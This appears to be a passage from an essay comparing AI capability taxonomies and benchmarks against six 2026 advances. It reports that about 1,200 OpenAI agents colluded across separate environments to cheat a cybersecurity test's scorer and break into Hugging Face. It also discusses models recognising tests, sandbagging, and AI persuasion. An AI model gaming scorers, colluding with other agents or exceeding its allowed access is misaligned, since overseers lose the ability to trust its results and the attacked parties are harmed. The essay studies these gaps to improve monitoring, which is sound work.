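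Evidence of coordination comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each running in a separate environment, helped one another cheat on a cybersecurity test between July 7 and 13, 2026. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had about 1,300 transcripts to analyze (beSpacific, 2026).

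The same incident is also evidence about whether models recognize tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes notice a test and take fewer covert actions when they do. According to Greenblatt, the agents in July 2026 most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They clearly knew they were in a test. This is weaker evidence of recognition than noticing a disguised test would be, because a scored cybersecurity challenge is obviously a test.

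### The six advances in nine schemes

None of the schemes' publishers made the placements in the table below. They are an original reading of the published categories, and other readers could reasonably change several of them. Each cell has one of four outcomes:

- *Tested:* one category covers the advance, and at least one of the scheme's instruments could detect it.
- *Untested:* one category covers the advance, but none of the scheme's instruments could detect it.
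- *Spread:* several categories each cover a part of the advance.
- *None:* no category covers what is new about the advance.

The instruments are Epoch AI's benchmarks, the 43 agent benchmarks for O\*NET, the six audited benchmarks for the EU's lists, and each remaining publisher's own tests.

| Scheme | Software work | Open mathematics | AI research | Persuasion | Agent coordination | Recognizing a test |
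|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's domain scores | Tested | Tested | Spread | None | None | None |
| O\*NET occupations | Tested | Untested | Untested | Spread | None | None |
| OECD's nine scales | Spread | Spread | Spread | Spread | None | None |
| CHC-based ten domains | Spread | Untested | Spread | Spread | None | None |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Spread | Spread | Spread | Untested | None | None |
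| Fudan team's 14 domains | Spread | Spread | Spread | Spread | None | None |
| ADeLe's 18 demand scales | Spread | Spread | Spread | Spread | None | None |
| OpenAI's threat categories | Untested | None | Tested | None | None | Untested |
| EU's capabilities and propensities | Spread | None | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Only 4 of the 54 cells are "tested", while 10 are "untested", 21 are "spread" and 19 are "none". These counts don't measure how much each scheme covers, because six conspicuous advances are not a fair sample of everything AI can do.

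Software work is the easiest advance to place. Epoch AI has a software engineering score, and its *METR Time Horizons* adds METR's results to Epoch AI's benchmark collection. ADeLe has a scale for how long a task takes a competent person, which is also how METR measures tasks, but long software projects rate high on several other ADeLe scales too. OpenAI's closest category is long-range autonomy, for which it is still developing tests.

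The CHC-based list devotes a whole domain to mathematics, but GPT-5 already had full marks in it, so a model that also solves open problems can't score any higher. Applied literally, ADeLe's formula can't assign a level to such problems. The formula uses the share of people who can answer a question to work out how large a group must be to have a 95% chance of including someone who can. For an unsolved problem that share is zero, so no group is large enough.

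O\*NET lists mathematicians and computer research scientists as occupations. Both cells are "untested" because the agent benchmarks in that job family mainly involve programming. A few suitable tasks among the 72,342 would change this. Persuasion is "spread" because it is part of sales, fundraising, law and other jobs, although O\*NET's separate list of work activities has an entry for selling or influencing others.

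The most debatable cell is the EU's "untested" rating for persuasion. The audit found 642 questions labelled for manipulating, persuading or deceiving, which would be enough under the plain rule for coverage. But they only collect a model's answers, so they don't measure whether a person changed their mind. A model's ability to recognize a test is also hard to place in OpenAI's list. The nearest category is sandbagging, because a model has to recognize a test before it can sandbag deliberately, but it could recognize one without changing its behavior.

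AI research is the clearest example of why threat categories are useful, because a faster rise in a benchmark index would not by itself have raised the question of whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration." In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report on Anthropic and thinks the company has already crossed it.

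### Why most schemes miss agent coordination

The agents in the July incident had to communicate, plan, divide work and find security flaws. Most ability lists include some of these skills, and the break-in fits Epoch AI's cybersecurity score and OpenAI's cyber category. An analyst could therefore file the whole incident under "cyber" and record nothing about how the agents cooperated.

Combining the scores for the separate skills wouldn't solve this, because they describe one system at a time. Suppose a single agent has a 0.1% chance of making a certain discovery. It would almost certainly fail a test that required the discovery. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

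1 − 0.999^1,200 = 70%

If the agents share what they find, all of them have it. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 0.1%.

Among the ability lists, Google DeepMind's "social cognition" category comes closest to covering groups of agents, since it concerns how a system deals with others. Testing it could show that one agent cooperates well, but not what a group of 1,200 can achieve. METR's time horizon has had the same limitation. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that none of its original tasks involve interacting with other autonomous agents.

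The agents also showed a propensity to work together, since they did so even though OpenAI had put them in separate environments. A test that asks agents to cooperate would measure whether they can, not whether they will do so unasked. Of the nine schemes, only the EU's Code has a category for this, "colluding with other AI systems", which it correctly lists as a propensity. The audit of popular benchmarks found no questions on collusion. However, the cooperation contest that Tešić and colleagues analyzed shows that testing agents in groups is feasible.

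Even a good public test might not have given a warning in July, because most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model that outsiders couldn't access. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of it.

### How persuasion loses its place

Most schemes include the abilities behind persuasion, but it's easy to test the wrong ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage in persuasion came largely from how much information it could deliver, whereas someone who regards persuasion as a social skill would probably test empathy and theory of mind.

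AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. AI then did no better than debaters who had received eight hours of coaching against it. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments about 12 points weaker, but felt only about 7 points less understood.

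Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. In the CHC-based list, these results fall under knowledge, writing, speed and producing ideas quickly. No social ability stands out, and a model that scores better on factual accuracy might not be more persuasive.

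Only some developers' frameworks would record the advance. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, 14 months before these results appeared. Google DeepMind's safety framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test for severe harm, so their results alone can't show that a model has crossed it.

The experiments also measured capability rather than propensity, since the researchers told the AI to persuade. Among participants who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Anyone monitoring persuasion would have to decide whether the category means short-term or lasting changes of mind.

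### If benchmark scores rise together, do the gaps matter?

Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks suggest that a monitor could estimate a missing score from the scores it has. If the monitor has no other evidence about an ability, an estimate from a general index is better than a blind guess. Epoch AI also expects progress on the Erdős problems to correlate at least somewhat with progress in mathematics generally, although it warns that this inference isn't certain.

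The median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories leaves more than half of the variation in ranks unexplained, since 0.68² = 0.46. Even if mathematics and programming have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between mathematics and persuasion could be anything from −1 to 1. To extend these correlations to untested domains, a monitor has to assume that those domains resemble the tested ones.

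Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers automatically. These answers are also the easiest to check in a benchmark, so the domains with the most tests are often the ones where this training works best. Their scores may rise together partly for that reason.

METR's November 2026 update fits this explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially while tasks that require judgment lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A coding score would not have revealed this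 gap, though two examples are too few to measure its size across all work that requires judgment.

The persuasion experiments provide a more direct counterexample. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages eliminated its advantage over the coached debaters, but didn't make the underlying model any worse at mathematics. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were uncorrelated, so one measure of persuasion may not even predict another.

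The estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled relies on the same assumption, because it comes from a benchmark index. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. The index could also understate the improvement if automating more of the research speeds up progress further. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research. He points out that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time in the company's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

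### Four remedies

The easiest remedy is an "other" category for whatever doesn't fit elsewhere. Nobody can write a benchmark for "other", so its entries have to come from observation, and incident reports are an obvious source. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehavior systematically and investigate the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers. Someone could record the July attack in such a log as both a cyberattack and a case of coordination.

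A trend in the number of entries under "other" would be meaningless because the category mixes unrelated things. "Other" also needs a rule for when several similar entries become their own category, or they will pile up. An incident log misses advances that cause no trouble, such as a mathematical proof.

Open-ended testing can find advances before they cause an incident. METR's investigation at Anthropic was open-ended because it combined internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research center CSET, also calls existing benchmarks insufficient for tracking automated AI research.

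This approach is expensive and hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify but says publishing the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Open-ended evidence can also be poor. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regarded this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Open-ended work is therefore better for discovering an ability than for tracking it, which would require a repeatable test.

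A third option is to revise the list on a fixed schedule. Yearly revisions may be too infrequent, since Stanford HAI finds that models now master within months tests meant to last for years. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

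Revising a test suite is less disruptive if evaluators run the same models on both the old and new versions. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. It couldn't do this for every model, partly because some were no longer available.

Even a sensible revision can erase an advance from the record. Epoch AI proposes that when a new model may have seen published solutions in training, all models should be compared only on the problems still unsolved at the new model's training cutoff. For a model trained after October 29, that would leave at most 51 of the 68 problems. Both problems that Astra solved in the September run would be excluded, so its score from that run would fall from 3% to 0%. A monitor should keep the original score next to the revised one. It should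 also keep the original categories when a list is revised, because OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion from its list shortly before the ability became much better documented.

The fourth remedy is to use two taxonomies together. Two of the six advances, software work and open mathematics, each fit a single category in Epoch AI's domain scores, and the other four each fit one in the EU's lists. Only Epoch AI's two categories are tested, but tests could be commissioned for the other four. Adding OpenAI's tests for self-improvement would raise the number of tested advances to three.

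The two sets of results should stay separate, because software work also appears in several of the EU's categories and would be counted more than once in a total. It's easy to find a pair of lists that covers advances already known, and a seventh advance could fall outside both. Combining lists with different origins, in this case existing tests and feared harms, gives the best chance of including it. Pairing the OECD's scales with Google DeepMind's faculties would leave coordination and test recognition without a category, because both lists start from the abilities of a single person.
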